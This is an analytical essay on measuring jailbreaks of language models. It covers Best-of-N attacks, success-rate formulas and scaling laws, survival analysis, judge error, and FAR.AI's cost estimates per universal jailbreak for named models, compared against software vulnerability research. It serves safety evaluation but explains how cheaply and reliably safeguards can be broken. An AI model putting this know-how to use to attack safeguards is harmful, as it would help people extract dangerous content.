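*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that sends randomly altered copies of a harmful request until one gets a harmful answer. The researchers then resent prompts that had worked, 100 times each at temperature 1. On average, text prompts worked on 30% of the repeats, images on 25% and audio on 15%. The paper also found that hosted models' answers vary even at temperature 0, which should in principle give the same answer every time, because of rounding errors and the way operators spread the computation over many machines.

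Some of that drop is a selection effect. A prompt with a 5% chance of success that happens to work once is listed as a working jailbreak alongside one with a 90% chance. Anyone who reports a jailbreak after a single success doesn't know its success rate, which is probably lower than it looked.

Classifiers also add randomness. Timm and colleagues sent harmful requests ten times each, with no jailbreak, and found that the screening in front of a model sometimes blocked a request on one run and let it through on another. On the more technical of their two sets of biology requests, the screening for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol blocked 80.6% of the repeats.

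Operators also change models and classifiers without changing the product's name, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's biology classifier. An outsider who sees a prompt stop working can't immediately tell whether the operator changed something or the prompt failed by chance. Suppose the success rate fell from 30% to 15%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, the outsider would need about 120 tries before the change and 120 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level.

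### Three success rates

If a single prompt has only a chance of working, "exploitable" has to become a rate, and people use at least three. Let p be the per-attempt rate for one request. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the per-request rate, the chance of at least one success in n attempts, is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The rate across requests is the average of this quantity over a test set, where each request has its own p. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this average ASR@N, or ASR@1 when the attacker gets only one try at each request.

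ASR@1 is not enough to work out ASR@N. In all three of the invented test sets below, 1% of attempts succeed on average.

| Test set | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has p = 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Half have p = 0.02, half have p = 0 | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| One in 100 always works, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A tester who tries each request once can't distinguish these test sets, and ten tries barely separate the first two. An attacker who tries each request a thousand times succeeds on every request in the first set and half of those in the second. For a given average p and more than one try, the share of requests that succeed at least once is always lower when p varies between requests, because (1 − p)ⁿ is a convex function of p. Intuitively, extra tries are wasted on easy requests that have already succeeded.

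We can also infer from test results whether requests differ in difficulty. The tester in the earlier example succeeds on 15% of attempts and breaks 60 of 100 requests with ten tries at each. If the requests were equally hard, ten tries at each would break about 80, so some must be much harder than others.

The ranking of two attacks can even reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that random alteration had a lower ASR@1 than a rival method called ADV-LLM, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. A leaderboard based on single attempts would therefore misrank them for an attacker willing to make fifteen. Retrying can also work without a jailbreak. When Timm and colleagues sent Grok 4.5 each of their 360 plain requests ten times, it gave real help at least once on 15 of them.

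What counts as an attempt matters as well. Suppose one variant in ten always works on a certain request and the other nine never do. An attacker who tries ten fresh variants succeeds 65% of the time, while one who picks a variant and sends it ten times succeeds 10% of the time. Both have a per-attempt rate of 10%. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, keeps the two apart by writing the chance of success on a request, with N fresh variants and M repeats of each, as

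1 − [average over variants of (1 − p)ᴹ]ᴺ.

Hughes and colleagues jailbroke GPT-4o on 56% of requests by sending 500 randomly altered copies of each request, about 22 times the share they jailbroke by sending each request unaltered 500 times.

All these formulas assume the attacker can retry forever, but the operator of a hosted service may notice the attempts and close the account. If each failed attempt has a chance c of getting the account closed, and the attacker can't open another, the chance of ever succeeding is p / (p + (1 − p)c). With p at 1% and c at 5%, that is about 17%, compared with near certainty if retries were unlimited. An ASR measured without account controls therefore applies to an attacker with an unlimited supply of accounts.

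### How mixtures produce power laws

Hughes and colleagues ran their attack on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A single plain request got help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, 0.6% of the time. With 100 altered copies per request the ASR was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. Across most models the results fitted a power law,

−log(ASR) ≈ aN⁻ᵇ,

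where a and b are constants fitted to each model. When the ASR is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to the share of requests still unbroken. With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts would cut that share in half. Fits to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final ASR, after 7,200 or 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

The power law is unexpected because the chance that n attempts at a single request all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the same jailbreak data request by request. They found that the failure rate fell exponentially for each request and followed a power law only when averaged across requests.

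Suppose the requests in a test set have values of p, the chance that a single try succeeds, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of requests that have not succeeded after n tries is the integral of (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 1/(n + 1). That share is 10% after 9 tries and 1% after 99. A single request with p = 0.5 would have only a 0.2% chance of still failing after 9 tries. The average falls slowly because the easy requests succeed early and leave those with a tiny p.

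More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the exponent comes from the requests with p near zero. If their density there is C·pᵇ⁻¹, where C is a constant, then for large n one can replace (1 − p)ⁿ by e⁻ⁿᵖ, and the average unbroken share becomes

∫ C pᵇ⁻¹ e⁻ⁿᵖ dp ≈ C Γ(b) n⁻ᵇ,

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant once b is fixed. The converse also holds under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies a pile of very hard requests. This explains an exception in the original data. The ASR on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law because the attack broke every request within the budget, which left no pile of hard ones.

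Feng and colleagues turned the idea into a forecasting method. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, and estimate its parameter α from n tries per request. The forecast for N tries is then

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α.

If 100 tries break 70% of requests and the power-law exponent α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 88%. In their tests, forecasts for 1,000 tries based on 100 missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They warn that α is specific to the chosen set of requests under a given attack, model and judge, and may change if the requests do. It is therefore a poor candidate for a lifecycle statistic of the model alone.

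Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) dispute the shape of the curve in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*. They found slow polynomial growth without a jailbreak, but much faster growth when they added a strong adversarial string to the prompts of weaker models. They model the share of requests still unbroken after k tries as roughly C·k^(−ν)·e^(−μk), where ν sets the polynomial part and μ the exponential part. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and a power law remains. If even the safest request has a 1% chance of being broken on each try, for example, μ is about 0.01 and the exponential part eventually dominates. For a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, growth stayed roughly polynomial even under attack.

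Biroli rejects both laws as descriptions of the model. In attacks on small open models with 400 harmful prompts and up to 10,000 variants of each, the exponent kept changing, from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. The later switch to exponential growth came from the size of the test set. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the average follows that request's exponential decline. When Biroli used random subsets of the prompts, the switch came later for larger subsets, as expected if the size of the test set caused it.

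The arithmetic behind that argument is hard to dispute, and it may also explain the pattern Halder and colleagues reported. A stronger attack raises the p of the hardest request, so the switch happens after fewer attempts. But Biroli tested models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and nobody has shown which curve the largest hosted models follow over millions of attempts. The choice of curve hardly matters for numbers of attempts close to those already tested, but it can determine whether a model looks safe in a forecast for a hundred times as many.

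### Tries as a measure of time

The survival methods that Ablon used for secret vulnerabilities can be applied to jailbreaks by counting tries instead of days. Topol (2026) did this in May in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, using three small models and 60 HarmBench prompts, 20 from each of three categories. The experiment repeated each prompt verbatim until the model gave harmful help or had resisted ten times. The Kaplan-Meier calculation treated prompts that the model resisted all ten times as censored observations.

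| Model | Broken within ten tries | Surviving five tries | Surviving ten tries | Reported median tries to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 52% | 57% | 48% | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10% | 92% | 90% | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7% | 97% | 93% | 6 |

The comparison between models is sound. Phi-3 Mini was clearly weaker than Llama and Qwen (p < 0.0001 in each comparison), while the data showed no clear difference between those two. The problems begin with the hazard, which here is the chance that the next try succeeds on a prompt where every earlier try failed. Phi-3 Mini's hazard fell over the ten tries. Topol describes the first six as a "critical window where safety guardrails weaken" and suggests monitoring the conversation more closely or resetting it during that window.

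But each try already began in a fresh conversation. The model kept no memory of earlier tries, and its parameters did not change, so nothing could weaken or recover between the first try and the tenth. The hazard can fall without any such change. Suppose 32 of the 60 prompts have a constant 30% chance of success on every try and the other 28 never work. The overall hazard is 16% on the first try. By the sixth, most of the 32 have succeeded and dropped out, and the hazard is 5%. By the tenth, it is about 1%. This invented mixture leaves 56% of prompts unbroken after five tries and 48% after ten, almost exactly what Topol measured for Phi-3 Mini. The match shows that the data give no reason to believe in a window of weakness, though it doesn't prove that the prompts divide this way, because two adjustable numbers can easily fit two measurements.

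Detecting a real change over repeated tries would require sending each prompt hundreds of times and comparing its early and late success rates. Preferably, the tries would take place within one continuing conversation or come from an attacker who learns from refusals, since either could make the probability of success depend on earlier tries.

The medians are also misleading. A Kaplan-Meier median is the point at which half the prompts have succeeded, and Llama never reached it, because 90% of prompts failed on all ten tries. The reported median of 2 appears to cover only the six prompts that succeeded. For Phi-3 Mini, the survival curve crosses 50% between the sixth try and the tenth, so a median that included the prompts that never succeeded would be at least three times the reported one. For misinformation, Topol contrasts a median of 1 for Phi-3 Mini with 7 for Llama and 8 for Qwen. The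 Llama figure comes from one successful prompt out of 20, and the Qwen figure from three.

The medians leave out the cases that survived longest, a mistake that survival analysis is designed to prevent. The survival percentages at five and ten tries do not have this problem, so they are the numbers from the study worth using.

### What it takes to call a jailbreak "working"

Since a single success proves so little, testers need a rule for when to say that a jailbreak works. In their model of an attacker's costs, Timm and colleagues include a test to confirm that a jailbreak meets their 75% threshold. The number of samples K comes from a standard formula:

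K = ⌈ ( [z_α √(τ(1 − τ)) + z_β √((τ + δ)(1 − τ − δ))] / δ )² ⌉

Here τ is the 75% threshold, δ is a margin of 10 percentage points above it, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Setting z_α to 1.645 gives at most a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak whose true success rate is only 75%, and setting z_β to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of accepting one whose true rate is 85%. The two terms in the square brackets are about 0.712 and 0.301. Dividing their sum by 0.10 gives 10.13, and squaring that and rounding up gives 103.

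The number of samples needed rises quickly as the margin δ shrinks, because δ is squared in the denominator. A margin of 20 points needs 21 samples, and one of 5 points needs 441. To keep false acceptances at 5% with 103 samples, the attacker would have to require about 85 successes, but the cost model accepts a candidate with 78. Under the model's own formula, a jailbreak with a true success rate of exactly 75% would reach 78 successes more than a third of the time.

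The leaderboard tests ended up using 72 requests per domain, so a jailbreak needed 54 successes (75%) to pass. If each request succeeded independently with the same probability, a jailbreak with a true success rate of 70% would still pass about one time in five. Anyone dating the jailbreak's discovery would have to choose between its first success and the end of the confirmation test.

All of this assumes that successes can be identified reliably. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against 600 human-labeled responses. It missed 23.6% of the true successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those averages applied to every jailbreak, one that worked on a share t of requests would have a measured success rate of 0.764t + 0.023(1 − t), so a measured rate of 75% would require a true rate of 98%.

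In a small biology sample, the judge missed a third of the true successes and had no false positives. At that rate, even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67%. Yet ten expert-built jailbreaks reached the 75% threshold in biology on an earlier Grok model, so the judge must miss far fewer successes with some jailbreaks than with others. The threshold is therefore stricter than it appears, by an amount that varies from case to case.

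When an attacker can retry, a judge's false positives matter more than its misses. A miss only delays the attacker's recorded success, since a later attempt will also succeed, but false positives accumulate. With a 2.3% false-positive rate and independent errors, a request on which the model never gives harmful help has a 90% chance of being recorded as broken within 100 tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that, in a comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterward. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request before counting it as broken.

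Hughes and colleagues had people review every flagged answer, so their results are less exposed to this error. Purely automated figures can be far off. One of Biroli's judges flagged 4.4% of answers as unsafe, and another flagged 0.3% of the same answers. In a blind audit, people rated as harmful only 14% of the answers the first judge flagged and 79% of those the second flagged. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published conclusions about which system is safer rest on ASRs that are not comparable. Two ASRs measured with different judges and different numbers of tries are a clear example.

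### Unreliable exploits and definite flaws

Software exploits are unreliable too, and a software researcher might object that nobody has abandoned the vulnerability lifecycle on that account. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) used an AI agent to build exploits for known flaws in the Android kernel, the core of the phone's operating system. They ran each of the 17 working exploits ten times, always on a freshly started virtual phone. The median success rate was 90%. Seven exploits succeeded every time, and 15 succeeded at least eight times in ten. The other two had success rates of 30% and 10%.

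The unreliable exploits depended on winning a race, which means acting in the brief gap between two kernel operations. Background network activity disrupted the timing of one. The other had to hit a gap of less than a microsecond and could also fail when the kernel rearranged its memory. With more work, the agent raised one exploit from four successes in ten attempts to ten in ten for $7.76, but it spent $305.43 on the 30% exploit without improving it.

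To an attacker, an exploit that works 30% of the time looks much like a jailbreak with the same success rate. The exploit may even be worse, because a failed race-condition exploit can crash the target phone, while an attacker whose prompt is refused can usually just try again. If the lifecycle model required reliable exploits, it would fail for some software too.

It needs a definite flaw, however, and an unreliable exploit doesn't make the flaw uncertain. Shehada and Qian identified vulnerable kernels by searching the code's history for the change that introduced each flaw and the change that repaired it. Every version in between has the flaw, whether or not anyone can exploit it. The flaw behind the 10% exploit was present in all ten trials, including the nine that failed. The agent also failed to produce a verified exploit for 21 of the 38 flaws it had triggered, but these failures are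 evidence about the agent and its budget, not about whether the flaws existed. Other people had already published working exploits for three of the 21.

For a fixed model, prompt, set of safeguards and temperature, a jailbreak has some probability p of succeeding on each attempt. This probability is as real as a flaw in a kernel, and a patient tester can measure it as closely as the budget allows, but there is no line of code to check when the attempts fail. Sorting jailbreaks by whether p is above zero doesn't help, because a model that samples at temperature 1 gives almost every possible answer some tiny probability, unless the operator's software discards unlikely tokens. One successful jailbreak proves only that p is above zero, whereas one successful exploit proves that the software flaw exists.

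Failures are even less conclusive. After n attempts with no successes, the 95% upper limit on p is roughly 3/n. After ten refusals, the most that any prompt got in Topol's experiment, the exact limit is 26%. After a thousand refusals, the limit is 0.3%, and if p is that high, an attacker who makes another thousand attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

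## How many jailbreaks there are and what finding one costs

Patching a software flaw leaves attackers with one fewer to find. How much this hinders them depends on how many flaws the program had. Removing 25 serious flaws roughly doubles the work of finding another if the program had 50, but makes no measurable difference if it had 50,000.

In the exposure calculation given earlier, λ, the number of new jailbreaks that outsiders find per month, is constant. A software vendor that keeps fixing flaws can hope that new ones will be found less often. Security researchers have long argued about whether this happens.

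### Does software run out of flaws?

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), imagines somebody who has just found a flaw in a widely used program and must decide whether to report it. A report leads to a patch, but it also tells attackers about the flaw while most machines are still unpatched. Call the damage from those public attacks C_pub. Silence costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same flaw independently. In that case users suffer a period of secret attacks, with damage C_priv, and then the public attacks as well. Reporting reduces the expected damage only if

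p_r (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub,

where p_r is the probability of rediscovery. If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p_r has to be above 80%.

Rescorla assumed that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be the next one found. The chance that a given flaw turns up again is then at most the share of all flaws that anybody ever finds, which depends on the size of the stock. To estimate that size, Rescorla used the Goel-Okumoto model from reliability engineering, in which people find flaws at the rate

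N b e^(−bt),

where N is the number of flaws at release and b is the hazard of discovery for each one. If N is limited, discoveries slow down as the stock shrinks. If they never slow down, N is effectively infinite and rediscovery is very rare.

Using ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, Rescorla looked at four operating system releases (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0) and found no significant decline in the rate of discovery for any of them. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Pooling all 1,391 usable vulnerabilities gave a half-life of about 2.5 years. But the data covered only a few years, in which new programs could not yet have old flaws, so this figure overstates how fast the stock of undiscovered flaws shrinks. Rescorla concluded that the evidence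 could not rule out that the stock was not shrinking at all, and suggested that people do rediscover a few obvious flaws while a large remainder hardly shrinks.

In a mailing-list debate that June, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that the bugs one person finds are the ones others are likely to find. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) reached a different answer using more accurate dates for when flaws were introduced. ICAT often failed to list old versions that had a flaw, which made flaws look younger than they were. Ozment and Schechter instead read through the source code history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They reasoned that if discoveries were not slowing down there, they were probably not slowing down in less careful projects either.

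Over 7.5 years, people reported 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, 87 of which had been in the code since before the study period began in May 1998. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability models and used the one that fitted acceptably to estimate that 67.6% of the old flaws had been reported. That implies about 129 old flaws in total, with 42 still to be found. Half of the reported old flaws took more than 2.6 years to find, and the true median is longer because this figure leaves out the flaws that nobody had yet reported.

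This is good evidence that the stock of flaws can shrink, at least in one carefully maintained program, but it shrank slowly. Neither study could measure how many people were searching or how skilled they were. Reports can fall because fewer flaws remain or because fewer people are searching, and they can hold steady while the stock shrinks if the search keeps intensifying.

### Rediscovery as a measure of the stock

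Overlap between searchers gives another estimate, one that does not depend on how the rate of discovery changes over time. If two teams search independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, then

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws that the teams find and m is the number they have in common. Two teams that each find 50 flaws and share 10 are probably drawing from a stock of about 250. If they share only one, the estimate is 2,500. Simon's objection matters here, because both teams will find the easy flaws first. Their overlap then makes the stock look smaller than it is.

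*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured rediscovery in more than 2,600 vulnerabilities from Chrome, Firefox, Android and the cryptographic library OpenSSL. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties had independently reported it. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered, with rates of 10.8% in Chrome, 14% in Firefox and 21.9% in Android. In OpenSSL, only two of 57 were rediscovered. Earlier estimates had ranged from 1% to 9%, and RAND's figure of under 6% a year for flaws in a private stockpile falls in that range.

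The new rates are probably too low as well. Once a flaw is public, people have little reason to report it again, so the method can detect a second finder only between the first report and the public notice. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Duplicates were also hard to count. Herr and colleagues had to revise their first results for Chrome because the bug tracker's "duplicate" label included repeat reports from the same person and pairs of reports generated by Google's own testing software.

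Rediscovery at these rates would be unlikely if there were an effectively infinite stock of equally obscure flaws. It fits better with Rescorla's own suggestion that some flaws are found by many people and many are found by hardly anyone. Searchers can also find the same flaw for reasons unrelated to how many flaws exist. For example, Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other.

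### FAR.AI's test of 1,500 jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues' jailbreak primitives can be combined in more than 100 million ways, too many to test, so they took samples. They drew 1,000 variants at random, spread evenly over the 23 core strategies. An experienced red-teamer, a person who attacks systems to test them, built another 500 by hand, also spread evenly over the core strategies, but could choose whichever additions tend to work in practice. All 1,500 were fixed attacks, which do not adapt to the target's answers.

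The variants went through three stages of testing, separately for each model and each of five harm domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. In the first stage, a variant had to succeed on at least four of eight requests from the domain. Those that passed then had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests. The variants that passed both stages ran on all 72 requests in the domain and had to reach the 75% threshold.

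The first stage saves a lot of money and rejects few variants that work well. If requests succeed independently, a variant with a true success rate of 75% passes this stage about 97% of the time, and one with a true rate of 20% passes about 6% of the time.

In July 2026 the test gave these results for the four newest models. A jailbreak that was universal in several domains counts once.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built variants | Average cost per jailbreak found by random search |
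|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random variants and 77% of the expert red-teamer's were universal jailbreaks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. Someone with the expert's experience would hardly need to search for a jailbreak against Grok, since most of the expert's variants worked. The expert did best in the same combinations of model and domain where random search did best, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than found different ones. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in either set.

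The automated judge misses some successful jailbreaks, so it could have missed some in the two strong models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A human check suggests it did not miss many. People reviewed 100 random attempts on each model and, after resolving disagreements, found no successful jailbreaks.

### What depletion would mean for jailbreaks

If the random sample is representative, more than six million of the 100 million combinations (6.3%) are universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. If its developer blocked the 63 known ones individually, an attacker's chance of success on the next random draw would fall by about one part in 100,000. By this measure, the supply of jailbreaks is much closer to Rescorla's infinite stock than the supply of vulnerabilities in any of the software in those studies.

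Operators can do better than this, because one repair can stop many variants. If half of the pool contained a certain optional addition and a classifier learned to block everything with it, the repair would remove about 50 million variants at once. But the attacker can leave the addition out. If the remaining variants work as often as before, finding one that works takes no longer, even though the pool is half as large.

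The number of jailbreaks left is therefore a poor guide to safety. An attacker's effort depends on what share of the variants they might sensibly try will work, so removing jailbreaks makes attacks harder only if it lowers that share. The results for Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 show no general fall. The number of expert-built universal jailbreaks dropped from ten to none in biology but stayed about the same or rose in the other four domains, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5.

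Repairs accumulate more reliably in software than in models because old code persists. Ozment and Schechter found that at least 61% of the lines in the last version of OpenBSD they studied had not changed since the first, so a flaw fixed in that older code stayed fixed. Training can change all of a model's parameters, and a new model may not resist every jailbreak its predecessor resisted.

The rediscovery rate is even less informative for jailbreaks unless people first agree on what counts as one jailbreak. If two attackers each drew 1,000 variants at random from 100 million, they would have on average 0.01 variants in common, so a rediscovery rate based on exact prompts would be almost zero. If both spread their draws over the 23 core strategies, as Timm and colleagues did, both would have tried all 23. The overlap formula would then estimate a stock of 100 million if it counted prompts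 or 23 if it counted strategies, from the same two searches.

Rescorla's argument about disclosure also changes for hosted models. It assumes that a fix makes the flaw public, and Rescorla noted that the balance could shift if vendors could repair flaws without disclosing them. The operator of a hosted model usually can, since it changes its own servers and need not announce anything. C_pub may then be close to zero, which makes reporting a jailbreak privately an easy choice even if the repair does little to slow the next discovery.

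### The price of a universal jailbreak

The $58 in the table is the amount FAR.AI spent on random search against Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks the search found. The organization's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a lower figure, $24, for Grok in the cyber domain alone.

Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak would pay for it. They imagine somebody who goes through the candidates in random order, tries each on eight requests, and runs the long confirmation test only on those that succeed on at least half. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes. The expected cost is

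c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (V / Σw) × R.

The first factor, c, is the average price of one attempt, which depends on the length of the text and the model's price. The expression in square brackets is the expected number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate gets eight attempts, and the share s that pass the screen get 95 more, which brings them to the 103 needed for confirmation.

V / Σw is the expected number of candidates the attacker goes through. V is the number of candidates in the pool, and w is each candidate's chance of passing both the screen and the confirmation, so Σw is roughly the number of universal jailbreaks in the pool. The last factor, R, raises the cost if the successful candidates are near-duplicates.

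For example, suppose an attempt costs 10 cents and one candidate in ten passes the screen. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate, which costs $1.75. If one candidate in 20 would pass both tests, the search costs $35. If the successes resemble each other enough that R is 2, the estimate doubles to $70.

The estimates for the two weaker models were as follows.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
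|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

The estimates of $102 to $206 for Grok are well above the $58 average, and the gap is larger in the cyber domain, at $206 against $24. In a random search, the first jailbreak should cost no more on average than later ones. If testing a candidate costs C and a share f of candidates are universal jailbreaks, the expected cost of finding the first is C/f, which is also the average cost per jailbreak found.

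The gap must come from the other differences between the calculations. The hypothetical attacker requires more proof, with a confirmation test of 103 attempts. The formula also counts marginal successes only partially. A variant that worked on exactly 75% of requests counts fully in the average, but it has only about a one-in-three chance of passing the attacker's tests as the formula models them. R raises the estimate further.

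R is hard to justify for an attacker using FAR.AI's own toolkit, because it makes jailbreaks look harder to find than they are. When someone tries candidates from a pool in random order, the expected number of tries before the first success depends on how many candidates work, not on how similar the working ones are. The correction makes more sense for attackers with a different pool, who might lack the one idea behind all the successes.

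The dollar figures also depend on the attacker's strategy. If the attacker skips the screen and runs the full confirmation test on every candidate, the estimates for Grok, excluding biology, rise to between $719 and $954. Timm and colleagues varied the other settings too, and the ranking of the models never changed, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single price.

These prices cover only the fees for processing text with the model. They leave out the work of collecting and adapting the 67 primitives, building the software that combines them, and creating the tests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that the parts of some successful jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories that anyone could find in about 15 minutes, though an attacker would still have to assemble the parts.

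### What zero in a thousand can show

Timm and colleagues give the cost as more than $14,200 in every domain for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They found no universal jailbreak, so Σw is close to zero and the formula would give an almost infinite cost. They avoid this with the rule of three, the same 3/n bound that applies to a single prompt after n refusals. If none of n random variants is a universal jailbreak, the upper bound on the share f of universal jailbreaks is about 3/n, the value at which the chance of missing every one, (1 − f)ⁿ, falls to 5%.

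All 1,000 random variants failed, so we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the pool are universal jailbreaks. In a pool of 100 million, that could still be as many as about 300,000. The 500 expert-built variants do not tighten this bound because they were not a random sample, but their complete failure is still informative because similar variants had done very well against Grok and Gemini.

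The $14,200 figure deserves less weight than the 0.3%. It is the same for all 12 combinations of model and domain in which random search found nothing, even though the formula uses each model's own price per attempt. It is also the same with and without the screen, although skipping the screen should multiply the cost by almost 13 when hardly any candidate passes it. Apparently one ceiling was applied to the whole table, so the figure is of little use for comparing models.

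The figure is an average, and random searches vary widely in cost, so some attackers could succeed after spending less. If the average cost really were $14,200, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of success after spending $1,420.

The bound also applies only to this pool of fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target because running them across so many variants and requests would have cost too much. Such attacks can work even against well-defended systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built an automated one that got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

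### Expert effort

Where random search finds nothing, skilled people's time is a better measure of the effort required than the price of queries. AISI's red team has the longest public record of this kind of work. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies described two years of testing with most of the leading AI companies. The team looked for universal jailbreaks that could give a user accurate, harmful help through a process requiring many exchanges. It found them in every system it tested, but they took significantly more effort to find where developers had dedicated engineering to their safeguards. According to Davies, the attacks also had to become more sophisticated as the defenses improved.

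An operator could use such a record to estimate λ. Suppose outsiders together spend 200 hours a month looking for jailbreaks in a model, and each jailbreak takes 100 hours to find. They will find two a month, the rate assumed in the earlier calculation, where the model was exposed 49% of the time with repairs taking 10 days. If better safeguards raise the effort to 400 hours per jailbreak, λ falls to one every two months and exposure to about 15%. In this example, making jailbreaks four times as hard to find helps more than halving the repair time, which lowered exposure to 28%. But nobody knows how many hours attackers spend, and they may spend more as jailbreaks become rarer.

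At the other extreme, finding a jailbreak can take no effort. *Security Stress Test* (2026), a FAR.AI report from May, found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Because that jailbreak existed before the new model's release, the time from release to discovery was zero. Low-skill attacks on the new model succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

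The common claim that anybody can produce a new jailbreak cheaply held in 2026 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 but not for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, at least for the fixed attacks in FAR.AI's pool. Timm and colleagues attribute the difference to more than a year of work on several layers of defense. If they are right, the cost of finding a jailbreak depends mainly on the defenses the operator has built. A lifecycle statistic that pooled jailbreaks across companies would average over differences of more than a hundredfold.

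Such differences also go out of date quickly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests 54 models with single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks, had added newer models by November 2026. In its chemical weapons test, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon. We can't calculate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak from these rates, because a rate of 1.4% could mean that most attacks occasionally work on one request or that a few attacks work on nearly all requests. An attacker would soon find a universal jailbreak only in the second case.

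### AI has made software flaws cheaper to find

Some of the evidence that software flaws are expensive and jailbreaks are cheap is old. The market prices that Bilge and Dumitras reported are more than a decade old, and RAND's account of researchers' preparation time is from 2017. AI agents can now find some software flaws for very little money.

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated on 25 November 2026, tests agents on 100 web applications built around flaws from its creators' security research. The agents get no source code or hints, and they must prove each of four steps of an attack. Claude Opus 5 solved 22, the most of any of the 31 configurations. Hy4 Flash had the lowest cost per success, solving nine at $1.24 each.

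By that measure, a software flaw costs less than a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5. But the comparison makes the agents look better than they are, because every application in the test has a flaw to find, whereas somebody who examines a real product may spend weeks on code with no flaw they could find. The average also covers only nine successes and excludes the 91 applications that Hy4 Flash failed to break. And a flaw in one small web application is worth far less to an attacker than one in a browser that a billion people use. Even so, the benchmark makes it hard to argue that finding software flaws is inherently expensive.

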